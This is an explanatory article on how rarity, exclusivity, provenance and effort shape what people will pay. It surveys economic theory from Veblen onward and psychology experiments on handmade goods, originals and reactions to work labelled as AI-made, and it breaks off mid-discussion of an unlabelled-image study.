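# Human values that depend on scarcity and effort, and what AI abundance does to them

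## What are values that depend on scarcity, provenance or effort?

Besides what they can see, hear or taste in a thing, people often care how rare it is, who made it and how much work it took, and they pay more for it because of those facts. Economists have written about such values since the nineteenth century, mostly in relation to luxuries, handmade goods and works of art. The subject has become more pressing since computer programs began to produce competent images, music and text at almost no cost, because good works of these kinds no longer have to be rare or take much labour.

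In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon that sold for ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminium one that sold for ten to twenty cents. The silver spoon was no better for eating with, and Veblen thought it was commonly worse. To test whether people were paying for its beauty, he imagined that a close inspection showed the supposed hand-wrought spoon to be an imitation, good enough to fool anyone but a trained eye. The spoon would look the same as before, but its utility to the owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would drop at once by "some eighty or ninety per cent, or even more". Looking like the silver spoon would add almost nothing to the value of the cheap one, so long as anyone could buy it for pennies. Veblen concluded that much of the pleasure people take in costly things is "our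 sense of costliness masquerading under the name of beauty".

Veblen guessed the percentages without experimental evidence. His example also combines several losses. The owner believed that the spoon was silver, that a craftsman had spent hours making it, and that most households could not afford one. The discovery disproves all three beliefs, and the owner also loses the scrap value of the silver. Veblen thought the owner minded the loss of costliness. In Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*, Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni apply the spoon example to AI writing and think Veblen misjudged it, because people also value human creations for the deliberate labour and expertise they embody. The example cannot settle the disagreement, because the costlier spoon also took more labour to make.

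### Four things a person may care about

Beyond a thing's perceptible qualities, a person may care about its rarity (how few exist), its exclusivity (whether others are shut out), its provenance (who made it, when and how, and who has had it since) and the effort that went into it. People seldom notice that these are different because they often occur together.

An object can be rare without having taken effort to make, and the reverse is also true. Collectors prize a misprinted stamp because only a handful survive, though the misprint was an accident that took no effort. A hand-knitted scarf might take someone twenty evenings, but it is neither rare nor exclusive, since knitters make scarves in great numbers and anyone with wool and patience can have one.

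Rarity and exclusivity are the easiest pair to confuse. A Rembrandt in a free public gallery is one of a kind, but anyone can go and look at it. A members' bar excludes nearly everyone, even if it serves the same gin as the pub next door. Veblen saw the difference in jewellery, whose chief purpose, he thought, was to make the wearer stand out from people "who are compelled to do without".

A grandmother's wedding ring is irreplaceable because of its provenance, even if a jeweller sells identical ones. An object can have provenance that took no effort, like an autograph, or take effort to make but have no known provenance, like a stranger's unlabelled knitting at a charity stall. Brands also depend on provenance. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas borrows the critic Dave Hickey's example of an Armani suit, which people don't buy for extra warmth. They want the name and the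 story behind it, but they also want something that other people want and mostly don't have, so the suit's provenance is hard to separate from its exclusivity.

Strictly, provenance includes how someone made a thing, including the labour involved. Effort still deserves separate treatment, because a person can care how many hours a thing took but not who made it, or the reverse.

### Positional goods and Veblen goods

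Economists have two older terms in this area. One is "positional goods", which Fred Hirsch coined in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* without defining it precisely. Tyssedal (2025) concludes in *What is a positional good?* that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply cannot grow, or can barely grow, without a loss of quality. The limit can be physical, as with Old Master paintings, because nobody can paint any more of them. It can also be social. A status symbol no longer confers status once everybody owns it, and an "undiscovered" beach is no longer what its visitors wanted once enough people have found it, even if the sand is as good as ever. Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the same book, that economic growth cannot satisfy the desire for distinction or exclusive access. Encyclopedia.com's entry *positional economy* gives the example of a company,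 where not everyone can be president however productive the company becomes.

The American economist Robert Frank later gave the term a different meaning, which most economists now use. He calls a good positional when its value to its owner depends heavily on how it compares with similar goods that others have. Tyssedal illustrates the difference with access to the seashore and housing. Seashore access is positional for Hirsch because there is only so much shore, but people enjoy the sea whatever their neighbours have. Housing is positional for Frank, even though builders can always put up more houses, because people judge a house by the houses around it. Frank's sense fits the case of AI better, because AI changes what other people can have but not how much shore there is.

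A Veblen good is one that people demand more of when its price rises. Some economists modelled this by assuming that buyers enjoy high prices. Bagwell and Bernheim (1992), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Pure Profits, and the Luxury Tax*, objected that people want status and do not pay high prices "for the sheer pleasure of being overcharged". In their model, each household knows its own wealth, but its neighbours see only what it buys in public. Firms sell the same product under different labels. A rich household can show its wealth by buying a lot of a cheap brand or by overpaying for a little of an expensive one, but it must do so in a way that poorer households will not copy.

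Overpaying is the better way to signal wealth when households can go bankrupt. A household near bankruptcy has little left to lose, so at high levels of spending it gives up less comfort for a further purchase than a rich household does. The rich can therefore deter imitators with less total spending if they pay a high price for fewer items instead of buying in quantity. The result is a "luxury" brand that sells well above cost and is no better than the "budget" brand. Without the possibility of bankruptcy, the rich in the model would just buy large amounts of the budget brand, so the Veblen effect is less automatic than its fame suggests.

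Status goods of this sort are only one kind of positional good in Frank's sense. A place at a good school is also positional, because part of its worth is that it puts a child ahead of other applicants later on, but parents would be delighted to get it free. Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand*, distinguished the Veblen effect from the snob effect, in which a person wants a thing less because others are buying it. A price cut puts off a snob only if it leads more people to buy the good, but it directly reduces the good's value to someone who uses the price to display wealth.

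### A simple model

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a thing. One plain way to write down the influences on it is as a sum:

**willingness to pay = a × quality + b × effort + c × exclusivity + d × provenance**

Quality here means whatever a person could perceive in the thing without being told anything about it. Each weight measures how much the person cares about one factor, as the extra money they would pay for it with everything else about the thing unchanged. With effort measured in hours, *b* is what they would pay for one more hour of the maker's work. Similarly, *a* is what they would pay for a small improvement in quality, *c* for excluding some more of the other people who might have had the thing, and *d* for an origin they prize over one they are indifferent to. Weights differ between people and, for the same person, between goods. Someone who pays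 a lot for a handmade ring will usually put *b*, *c* and *d* at zero when buying screws.

The term *c* × exclusivity is the exclusivity premium, the extra value people give a thing because others cannot have it. The human premium, the extra value people give a work because they believe a person made it, is spread over *b* and *d*, since a buyer who learns that a person painted a picture learns something about both the labour and the origin. Rarity has no term of its own and counts only so far as it excludes others. The model would need a fifth weight to describe a collector who valued rarity for its own sake, even in things that anyone could enjoy.

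If willingness to pay for a $15 hand-wrought spoon falls as steeply as Veblen thought its utility would, buyers would still pay between $1.50 and $3 after the discovery. That amount is the quality term. The lost $12 or more is the sum of the other three terms, *b*, *c* and *d*, plus the scrap value of the silver. The example doesn't show how much each of the three terms contributes. Measuring that requires changing one property while holding the others constant.

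The model is a simplification, and at least one of its implications conflicts with the evidence. Because it is a sum, it implies that exclusivity adds the same amount of money whoever made the thing. In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of human-made work by 44% but that of AI-generated work by only 21%. Those percentages would be equal amounts of money only if the AI prints had started at about twice the price of the human ones, which is implausible. So *c* seems to depend on provenance. A buyer's belief about one property can also change how they perceive another. Someone who thinks a table took a month to build may find its joints finer. Still, the sum helps keep track of which property a given piece of evidence is about.

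### What cheap AI output changes

In June 2025 Google charged four cents for an image from its flagship image generator at the time, according to *Imagen 4 is now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Vernade and Odoom, 2025). A thousand different images cost forty dollars. People could already copy digital photographs for free decades ago, but now a new image made to order costs hardly more than a copy. Owning the only version of an image is less exclusive when other people can all quickly get something close to it. Value that depends on provenance is less affected, because no program can produce a drawing that a particular person made in 1890, though it may well produce one that looks similar.

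The other change is that quality has stopped being evidence of effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects and send a written proposal with each bid. Before large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) came into wide use, tailoring a proposal closely to the job took time, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

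*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same platform and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived. The fall was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to workers' past job records instead. In the model's terms, they put less weight on apparent effort and more on provenance.

For these employers, effort had instrumental value, which is the value a thing has as a means to something else or as evidence of it. They wanted able workers, and once effort was no longer reliable evidence of ability, they stopped using it without regret. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. A woman who keeps the lopsided scarf her father knitted, though she knows a shop sells warmer ones, does not seem to be using his labour as evidence of anything. Psychologists have several explanations for attachments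 like hers, and philosophers dispute whether effort or scarcity can make a thing good for its own sake. In the model, both she and the old employers have a positive *b*. The difference shows only when effort no longer indicates quality. An instrumental *b* should then shrink, while a final one should stay the same.

How far we can trust a measured weight depends on how the person expressed it. A stated preference is reported in words or ratings, with nothing at stake, so people can say that handmade things matter without having to buy any. A revealed preference is inferred from choices that require money, time or effort, such as the hires on Freelancer.com. But a purchase is ambiguous, because it shows that someone wanted the product as a whole without showing which of its qualities they wanted.

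The same ambiguity affects value learning, which means building an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback. Most recorded behaviour comes from a world in which good work was also laborious and fairly scarce. A system could attribute to quality the money people paid for effort and still predict nearly every purchase in that record. The mistake would begin to show only once quality and effort no longer went together.

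## Why do people value effort, originals and handmade things?

Psychologists began testing these preferences decades before generative AI. They usually show everyone the same object but tell each group something different about it, such as how long it took to make or who made it. If the groups rate it differently, the information must be the reason. This method lets a researcher vary one property and hold the others constant, which Veblen could not do when he compared handmade and machine-made spoons.

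It is harder to find out why people care about a property than whether they do. People may value effort for its own sake (final value) or because it leads to or indicates something else, such as quality (instrumental value). One way to tell is to see whether they still care how many hours a work took once they can judge its quality directly.

### Hours of work

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing better or more valuable because more work went into it. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues named it in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004). In their first experiment, participants read a poem, rated its quality and how much they liked it, and guessed what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those who thought the poet had spent 18 hours on the poem rated it higher and guessed a higher price than those who thought it had taken 4 hours.

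The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that *12 Lines* took 4 hours and *Big Abstract* took 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer the painting they believed had taken longer. The stated hours influenced self-described art experts about as much as everyone else. In the third experiment, participants judged pictures of medieval arms and armour. They heard that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece, and they saw either a sharp or a coarse, low-resolution picture of it. Participants rated the piece higher when they heard the longer time, and the difference was larger when the picture was coarse.

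The armour result fits the idea that people use hours of work as a stand-in for quality they can't see. The result for art experts fits less well, because someone who can judge a painting shouldn't need to know how long it took. But these experts were self-described, and the quality of a painting like *Big Abstract* may be hard for anyone to judge.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The painting result held up, but the poem result did not. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, another recruitment site, with mixed results. One possible reason for the difference, though only a guess, is that everyone in the painting experiment saw two works and how many hours each had supposedly taken, while each reader of the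 poem saw one work and one number, and few people know whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem. The replication left out the armour experiment, which is the most direct test of whether people use effort as a stand-in for quality.

People don't always count long hours in a work's favour, even when they notice them. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Cho and Schwarz told some participants the theory outright, and for others only changed whether they rated the work's quality or the artist's talent first. Participants inferred high quality from long hours only when they had the effort theory in mind. If good art takes talent, long hours may just mean that the artist struggled.

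This looks like a fairly fragile inference about quality. People may also value effort for itself, which a quality rating could hardly detect. Someone might think two poems equally good and still prefer to own the one that took longer to write. Kruger and his co-authors did ask how much people liked the poem, but they combined those answers with the quality ratings into a single score.

### Originals and perfect copies

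When a copy looks identical to the original, any difference in their value must come from something other than appearance. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments in which participants read about an original and a duplicate, with variations in the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and in how the two had come about. In one experiment, participants saw two very similar paintings and were told either that the second artist had copied the first or that the resemblance was a coincidence. The second painting lost much more value when participants believed it was a copy. Newman and Bloom concluded that people value an original partly because it is the result of a unique creative performance and partly because the artist physically touched it.

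Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Winner and her colleagues that largely answers the objection that the earlier participants were only reporting how the art market works. People can know that originals sell for more than copies without caring about originals. In Winner's experiment, participants saw an original artwork and then judged one of three identical copies, made by the artist, the artist's assistant or a forger. They rated the forger's copy lowest, as expected, since people disapprove of forgery. But they also rated the assistant's copy below the artist's, though the artist had signed both and both would sell for the same amount.

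People may also prefer an original because it is the only one. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical paper on art and authenticity, raises the question of whether people care about how many such works exist or about the history of the particular one. Winner's result favours history, because the artist's copy and the assistant's copy were equally common. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports related studies by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith. In the first, 37 undergraduates read about a student who makes an artwork or a tool. Either he or someone else then makes an exact duplicate, and the original is destroyed, leaving the duplicate as the only one. The researchers concluded that people think about whether an artwork has survived much as they think about whether a person has, because they see art as a physical extension of its maker. A new drawing therefore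 can't replace the old one in the way a new hammer can. The sample was small, though, and the study measured whether people see something as the same object, which is not quite the same as how much they value it.

### Handmade goods

In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) report four studies in which calling a product handmade made it more attractive. They think this is largely because people feel that handmade things symbolically "contain love". The effect remained when they controlled for other reasons to like handmade goods, including effort and quality.

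Fuchs and colleagues found that people were more inclined to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for someone they loved, but not for a more distant recipient. People also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they only wanted the best-performing product. This suggests that they didn't value handmade gifts just for seeming better made, since that should have appealed at least as much to buyers who wanted performance.

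The word "love" is a little odd here, because the maker is usually a stranger who has never heard of the recipient. According to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press release about the research, the effect appeared even when the customer did not know who had made the product. Perhaps people think the maker loves the work, and hope that some of this love will carry over to the gift. Or a handmade gift may just be a recognised way of showing affection, as flowers are. In that case the buyer values the handwork instrumentally, as a way to express affection, even though this value has nothing to do with quality.

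The appeal of handmade goods also depends on how people shop. Research by Tuba Degirmenci and others, announced by the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025), suggests that emotional language about these goods works on people who choose gifts slowly and carefully. For people in a hurry, Degirmenci advises leaving out how the product was crafted. This would be surprising if "handmade" were mainly a shortcut for judging quality, because hurried shoppers have the most use for shortcuts.

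### Scarcity as a cue

In the best-known experiment on scarcity, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975, *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*) offered each of 146 women students a chocolate chip cookie from a glass jar that held either two or ten. In some conditions, a second experimenter first swapped the jar of ten for a jar of two, or the reverse. He said either that his own participants were eating more (or fewer) cookies than expected, or that there had been a mix-up. After tasting a cookie, each student rated how much she would like to eat more, from 1 ("very much") to 9 ("not at all").

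| What happened to the jar | Average rating (lower means more desire) |
|---|---|
| Ten cookies became two because others were eating them | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Ten became two because of a mix-up | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Two cookies throughout | 4.1 to 4.4 |
| Ten cookies throughout | 5.5 to 5.6 |
| Two became ten, for either reason | 6.3 to 7.2 |

Each of the first four rows covers two groups, one that expected many more students to take part and one that expected only a few. The last row covers four groups. Scarcity made students want more cookies, and the effect was larger when the supply dropped suddenly than when the jar had been nearly empty all along. But scarcity did not change how good they thought the cookies tasted. Students who saw two cookies throughout also did not suggest a reliably higher price per pound than students who saw ten.

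Worchel and colleagues offered two explanations. A student may infer that the cookies are good because other people have eaten them. She may also want something more because someone is taking away her freedom to have it, a response psychologists call reactance. The taste ratings are evidence against the idea that the students changed their opinion of the cookies. They had already eaten one when they answered and could judge for themselves, yet the number in the jar still affected how much they wanted another.

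The effect was not very robust. In a second experiment with 68 women, 13 worked out the hypothesis, and their ratings tended to go the opposite way. The rest showed the original pattern, but the effect of scarcity disappeared when the researchers analysed everyone together. Michael Lynn's 1991 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, supported the general claim that scarcity raises value. It did not support the idea that scarcity has more effect when other buyers have caused it, so that part of the cookie result may not generalise.

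Cheap images and text are most like the cookies in the last row of the table, because both were scarce before they became plentiful. Students wanted those cookies less than cookies that had been plentiful all along. But an exchange of jars that took a minute is weak evidence about a market that changed over several years. The experiment also doesn't show whether people want things purely because others lack them, which researchers have since tested more directly.

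### Five explanations and what they predict

Several motives could lie behind these findings, and one buyer may have more than one of them.

**Effort as evidence of quality.** More work often produces a better result, and buyers often can't judge the result themselves, so they learn to treat signs of work as signs of quality. They may keep doing so where more work no longer produces a better result.

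People value originals and handmade things partly because they feel they can read the maker's mind in them. The maker meant to express something, and the maker's choices left marks on that particular object. People start looking for intention early. *Behavioral Scientist* notes that three-year-olds call a splotch of paint a "painting" if someone made it on purpose and a "spill" if it was an accident.

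People may value originals and handmade things because they feel that the maker's touch passes on something of the maker, as though by contagion. This could also explain why they care about things a famous person owned but did not make. *From Hitler's Sweater to Dinosaur Fossils* (van Gerven, Land-Zandstra and Damsma, 2019) similarly explains the appeal of authentic objects by people's belief that a thing has a hidden essence.

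**Love or care.** People may see an object as containing the affection or attention that its maker put into it. On this view, the maker's attitude matters most, and the maker doesn't have to be skilled or famous.

**Status.** Handmade things and originals tend to be expensive and hard to get, so owning them can impress other people.

These explanations lead to different predictions in three situations: when the buyer can see everything about the thing's quality, when nobody will ever learn that the buyer owns it, and when a copy looks identical to the original.

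| Why people value the thing | Quality is fully visible | Nobody learns of the purchase | A perfect copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is evidence of quality | Preference disappears | Preference stays | Copy is worth as much |
| It bears a trace of the maker's mind | Preference stays | Preference stays | Copy is worth less, unless the maker expressed something in it too |
| The maker touched it | Preference stays | Preference stays | Copy is worth less, unless the maker touched it too |
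| Someone put love into it | Preference stays | Stays for one's own use, but may fade for a gift with no sender's name | Copy is worth less, unless someone made it with equal care |
| Owning it brings status | Preference stays | Preference disappears | Copy impresses just as much if it passes for the original |

The table oversimplifies status. A copy that fools everyone impresses people as much as the original does, but only while few people own copies. Once copies are common, the original may stop impressing visitors too, because they will assume it is another copy.

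### Which experiments tell them apart

Quality alone can't explain the preference for originals if participants believed the copies were identical, though some may have doubted it. Status doesn't explain Winner's result well either, since both copies carried the artist's signature and would fetch the same price. But the artist conceived and handled the copy that people preferred, and may well have put more care into it than an assistant would. People would therefore rank the copies the same way whether they valued the trace of a mind, the artist's touch or the love put into the work.

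Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015), in *The Mind in the Object*, tried to isolate the value people place on traces of a maker's mind. They asked 196 American adults to rate the value of a crystal wine glass on a scale from 1 to 9. Everyone read that skilled glassmakers had blown all the glasses by hand. Some participants read that each glass therefore had a slightly different shape, while others read that the company's special craft technique made all the glasses look identical. The glasses with varying shapes scored 6.87 on average and the identical ones 5.82. Both sets were handmade, so the difference is hard to explain by the maker's physical contact alone or by people treating handwork as a sign of quality. Kreuzbauer and colleagues think that removing the variation also removed each glassmaker's personal expression.

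When the description was about durability instead of shape, the result reversed. Glasses that all kept their shine equally long scored 6.79, and glasses that varied in how long they kept it scored 5.97. This is unsurprising, since people don't want a glass that goes dull sooner than the others, but it shows that they don't welcome every irregularity in handmade things. Kreuzbauer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pocket watches. Across their studies, the effect of the maker's expression applied to features that carried meaning, not to features that were merely useful or pretty.

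The glasses with varying shapes were also one of a kind, so participants might have been responding to rarity. To check this, the researchers asked whether the product was rare and whether it seemed to be a personal expression of its maker. Either answer alone could statistically account for the difference in value, but when they analyzed both together, only personal expression still mattered. The test is weak because it measured rarity with one question and personal expression with three, and a single question is usually less reliable. One of the three also mentioned a maker "with rare skills", so the two measures overlapped.

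 One of the three even mentioned a maker "with rare skills", so the two measures overlapped.

Their thought experiment makes a clearer case against rarity as the explanation. Suppose a program generated new Mondrian designs, each unique, that even an expert could not tell from Mondrian's own. The designs would be just as rare as his, yet most people would probably value them less. Experiments on AI-made work have since tested that guess.

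The value of physical contact with a person is harder to separate from the value of a trace of that person's mind. Newman and Bloom think the artist's touch adds value in its own right. Kreuzbauer and colleagues disagree, and think it matters only as one way of getting the maker's expression into the object. On their account, Rodin could shape several sculptures by hand from one prototype and each would count as his own statement, but three marble copies that a machine made from one clay model would be worth less. Their later experiments supported this, since duplicates kept their value as long as the maker's expression went into each one. But expression doesn't explain why Kennedy's briefcase is valuable, since he expressed nothing by carrying it. It also doesn't explain the value of the scarf that a father knitted for his daughter, which love explains better.

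Most of these experiments were not designed to measure status. People who rate a wine glass in an online survey have no one to impress, which suggests that status does not fully explain their ratings, though they may imagine owning the glass and showing it to guests. In sales of real art, status is hard to separate from other motives. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes a New York street stall that sold original canvases by the graffiti artist Banksy without naming him. The first buyer haggled two of them down to $30 each, when each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. That gap combines the value of Banksy having made the work with fame, status and the chance to resell at a profit.

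The closest thing to a test of whether people value effort when quality is held fixed comes from research on how they judge workers. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* sets out a design in which participants rate the morality of someone whose extra effort improves neither the quality nor the quantity of the work. *See me, judge me, pay me* tests the same effect and describes giving moral credit for such effort as a robust rule of thumb in judgements about work. People may do this because a hard worker seems a good person to cooperate with, in which case effort is again serving as evidence, this time of character. They can also admire someone's diligence without wanting to pay more for what that person makes.

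## Do people rate a work lower when told that AI made it?

People who learn that a program made a picture also learn that nobody spent weeks on it, no artist handled it, and perhaps nobody meant anything by it. If they value effort, an artist's touch, and intention, they should value the picture less once they know, even though it looks the same.

Researchers test this with a label experiment, adapting a method psychologists had already used to study hours of work and handmade goods. They tell a random half of the participants that a person made a work and the other half that AI made it. The label effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. Because both groups judge the same work, this difference reflects their beliefs about who made it. Comparing ratings of real AI pictures with ratings of real human ones could also reflect differences in quality. The labels don't have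 to be true, and many of these studies use false ones.

The method can't show which part of the belief matters, because the word "AI" changes what people assume about effort and provenance together. It may also change how exclusive the work seems, since people may suppose that the program could quickly produce a thousand similar pictures. Some researchers also show each participant both labels, on different works. Someone who rates a "human" picture and then gets an "AI" one can easily guess what the study is about.

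### How large the effect is

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combines the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. The studies date from January 2017 to September 2024 and compare art that participants believed was AI-made with art that was labelled as human-made or had no label. De Rooij grouped the results by the kind of judgement participants made.

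| What people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small and negative |
| Emotion and valuation, such as liking, beauty and awe | 27 | 94 | Small and negative |
| Meaning, such as intent, skill and profundity | 26 | 49 | Moderate and negative |

By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a moderate one about half. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person who saw the human label gives the higher rating about 56 times in 100 when the effect is small and about 64 times when it is moderate. With no effect, it would be 50. So the AI label lowers the average rating, but many people who think AI made a picture still rate it higher than someone who thinks a person made it.

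The effect is largest for meaning, which makes sense because judging skill or intent partly involves judging the maker. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler, Du and colleagues, 2023) also found, in four experiments with 1,708 people, that participants saw the same artwork as less creative when it was labelled as AI-made, and so felt less awe.

The effect on perception is stranger, because a label can't change the colours on a screen. In an interview for Dolan's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (2026), de Rooij said that the bias sometimes affects basic visual judgements. But people who dislike a picture may instead be marking it down on every scale, including colour.

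The label effect varied a lot between studies. It was larger among older participants, and larger online than in laboratories or galleries. The label harmed judgements of meaning less for representational art, which shows recognisable things, than for abstract art, but it harmed emotional responses more. Even after allowing for differences like these, the results varied more than chance would explain. De Rooij concluded that the bias is probably not a fixed feature of how people respond to art. The online result also matters when using these studies to predict behaviour, because an online survey is an odd way to encounter a painting, with little to attend to besides the image and its label.

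### Attempts to remove the penalty

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest research programme on writing, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Most participants read something ChatGPT had written and were told that it came from AI, a person, or a person using AI. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. The trade-magazine article *The authenticity penalty* gives the effect as 0.24 standard deviations, which is small, and reports a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments.

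Their early results had suggested a narrower effect. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the same three researchers found that the AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. They suspected that people object to AI mainly when the writing seems distinctly human. The later experiments did not support this. Neither the narrator's perspective nor the choice of poetry or prose reliably changed the penalty. It was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people in one experiment, but not in the next.

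The researchers then tried to remove the penalty. "We threw everything at it," Berg said in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. They asked some people to judge the writing as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. They had people read articles about how impressive AI's emotional or cognitive abilities were. They also gave the program a name and a gender, which increased the penalty in one experiment and had no effect in two repeats.

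Readers also gave lower ratings to work described as a collaboration between a person and AI. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read competition-winning short stories by human writers. The AI label lowered the stories' ratings by 0.39 points, and so did a label crediting a person who had used AI. ChatGPT hadn't written any of the stories, so its prose can't explain these lower ratings.

These are strong results for online readers of short texts. Dolan notes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) that the participants came from a platform whose users tend to be comfortable with technology, so other people might react differently. The experiments also tested responses to writers the readers knew nothing about, and someone who has followed a novelist for twenty years may care much more about who wrote the next book.

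### Human work gains by comparison

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments on pictures, with 2,965 participants in total. In the first, 119 people each rated 28 images, half of them labelled as AI-made. On a seven-point scale, the AI label lowered ratings of how expensive an image seemed by 0.45 points, ratings of skill by 0.30 and ratings of colourfulness by only 0.12. More than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the human and AI images apart without the labels.

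In the second experiment, each participant saw only one kind of label. The AI label still lowered ratings of expense and skill, but it no longer significantly affected ratings of colourfulness. The earlier difference in colourfulness may have appeared only because participants compared "human" and "AI" images one after another, which is a reason to doubt that a label changes what people see.

Horton and colleagues went on to study this comparison directly. In the fourth experiment, 789 people rated two paintings in a fixed order, and only the labels varied. These are the average ratings of the second painting:

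| Label on the first painting | Label on the second painting | Creativity of the second | Its estimated price | Estimated hours to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.62 | $148 | 36.0 |
| AI | Human | 4.85 | $153 | 32.6 |
| Human | AI | 4.24 | $112 | 18.3 |

People rated the painting labeled "human" as more creative when it followed one labeled "AI" than when it followed another labeled "human." The same thing happened in a fifth experiment with a wider range of images and a representative sample of 709 Americans, where the creativity score rose from 4.95 to 5.14. The comparison didn't reliably raise the estimated price or hours of work in either experiment, so the higher creativity ratings don't seem to come from people imagining that more work went into the painting. The gain is small, and it may not last if people see AI images all day instead of one at a time.

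The label effect could be a penalty for AI or a bonus for people. Comparing a human label with an AI label can't show which, because either would produce the same gap. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, also asked people to judge persuasive writing, such as advertisements, without knowing its source. Compared with these ratings, people rated a text higher when told that a human expert had written it, but no lower when told that AI was involved.

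The second experiment by Horton and colleagues seems to contradict this, since people rated AI-labelled images as less skilful than unlabelled ones. But the researchers assumed that participants would take unlabelled images for human work, and an earlier pilot study suggested that they were right. In that case the unlabelled images already had the bonus. The two findings may differ partly because people assume different things about an unlabelled advertisement and an unlabelled painting. Those assumptions may also have changed since 2018, when Horton and colleagues ran this experiment, because people now have more reason to suspect that a program made an unlabelled image.

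### How much of the effect is about effort

In Horton and colleagues' fourth experiment, the AI label roughly halved the hours people thought a painting had taken, and in the sixth it cut the estimate by 77%. People clearly believe that AI work takes less effort, but it is harder to show that they rate it lower for that reason.

Raj and colleagues asked about effort in three of their experiments. In one, with 2,753 readers, the AI label lowered effort ratings by about 1.2 points but ratings of quality, creativity and enjoyment by only 0.2. Among readers who gave a story the same effort score, the AI label was associated with higher ratings, by 0.2 to 0.4 points for stories in the third person. Taken at face value, this means that lower perceived effort explains more than the whole penalty.

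That result makes AI look better than it should, because a reader who enjoys a story may decide afterwards that it must have taken a lot of work. Someone who believes that AI wrote a story, but still thinks a lot of effort went into it, was probably impressed by it in the first place. The result compares that reader with an ordinary reader of the "human" version.

Perceived authenticity explains nearly as much. According to *The authenticity penalty*, it accounted for 0.292 points of a total effect of 0.327, or about nine-tenths, across eight of the experiments. Effort and authenticity can't each explain nearly all of the effect unless they are largely the same thing in readers' minds. Authenticity is also an unsatisfying explanation, because calling an AI story inauthentic may be little more than another way of saying that AI wrote it.

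Other researchers find a more limited role for effort. Bellaiche, Shahi, Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, found that the label's influence on liking and beauty depended on how much effort people saw in a picture, but its influence on profundity and worth did not. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) covers 990 evaluations of different kinds of writing. Readers' reasons for their reactions included effort, a loss of sincerity and a feeling that AI was out of place. Their opinion of the writer fell most for social and personal messages. Someone who gets a condolence note probably cares more about whether the sender meant it than how long it took to write.

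A better test would vary only the effort. Bellaiche and colleagues describe the closest experiment, by Chamberlain and others, in which people became less biased against machine art after watching videos of robots physically making it. The videos showed the work being done, but they also showed that the machine had a body and could touch the canvas, so effort may not have caused the change.

The evidence on collaboration is mixed too. If missing effort were the main problem, adding a human collaborator should restore some of the lost value. Raj and colleagues found that it restored none. In the sixth experiment by Horton and colleagues, people rated a collaborative painting below a human one and above an AI one. But they had just rated either a human or an AI painting for comparison, which may have encouraged them to put the collaboration in the middle. Effort probably explains part of the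 label effect, but nobody has yet measured how much.

### What people think when there is no label

Most pictures and texts that people come across aren't reliably labeled as human or AI work. In autumn 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers which of 50 pictures were made by humans. The set had 24 human pictures and 26 AI pictures, and he had left out AI images with obvious faults such as malformed hands. The median score among the 11,123 participants was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

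After judging the pictures, most respondents also named a favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the 9,152 who had both named a favourite and judged who made it. These people thought their favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time. Other respondents thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. Some people answer "human" more often than others, and some pictures look more human than others, so Chen and colleagues allowed for both with a regression:

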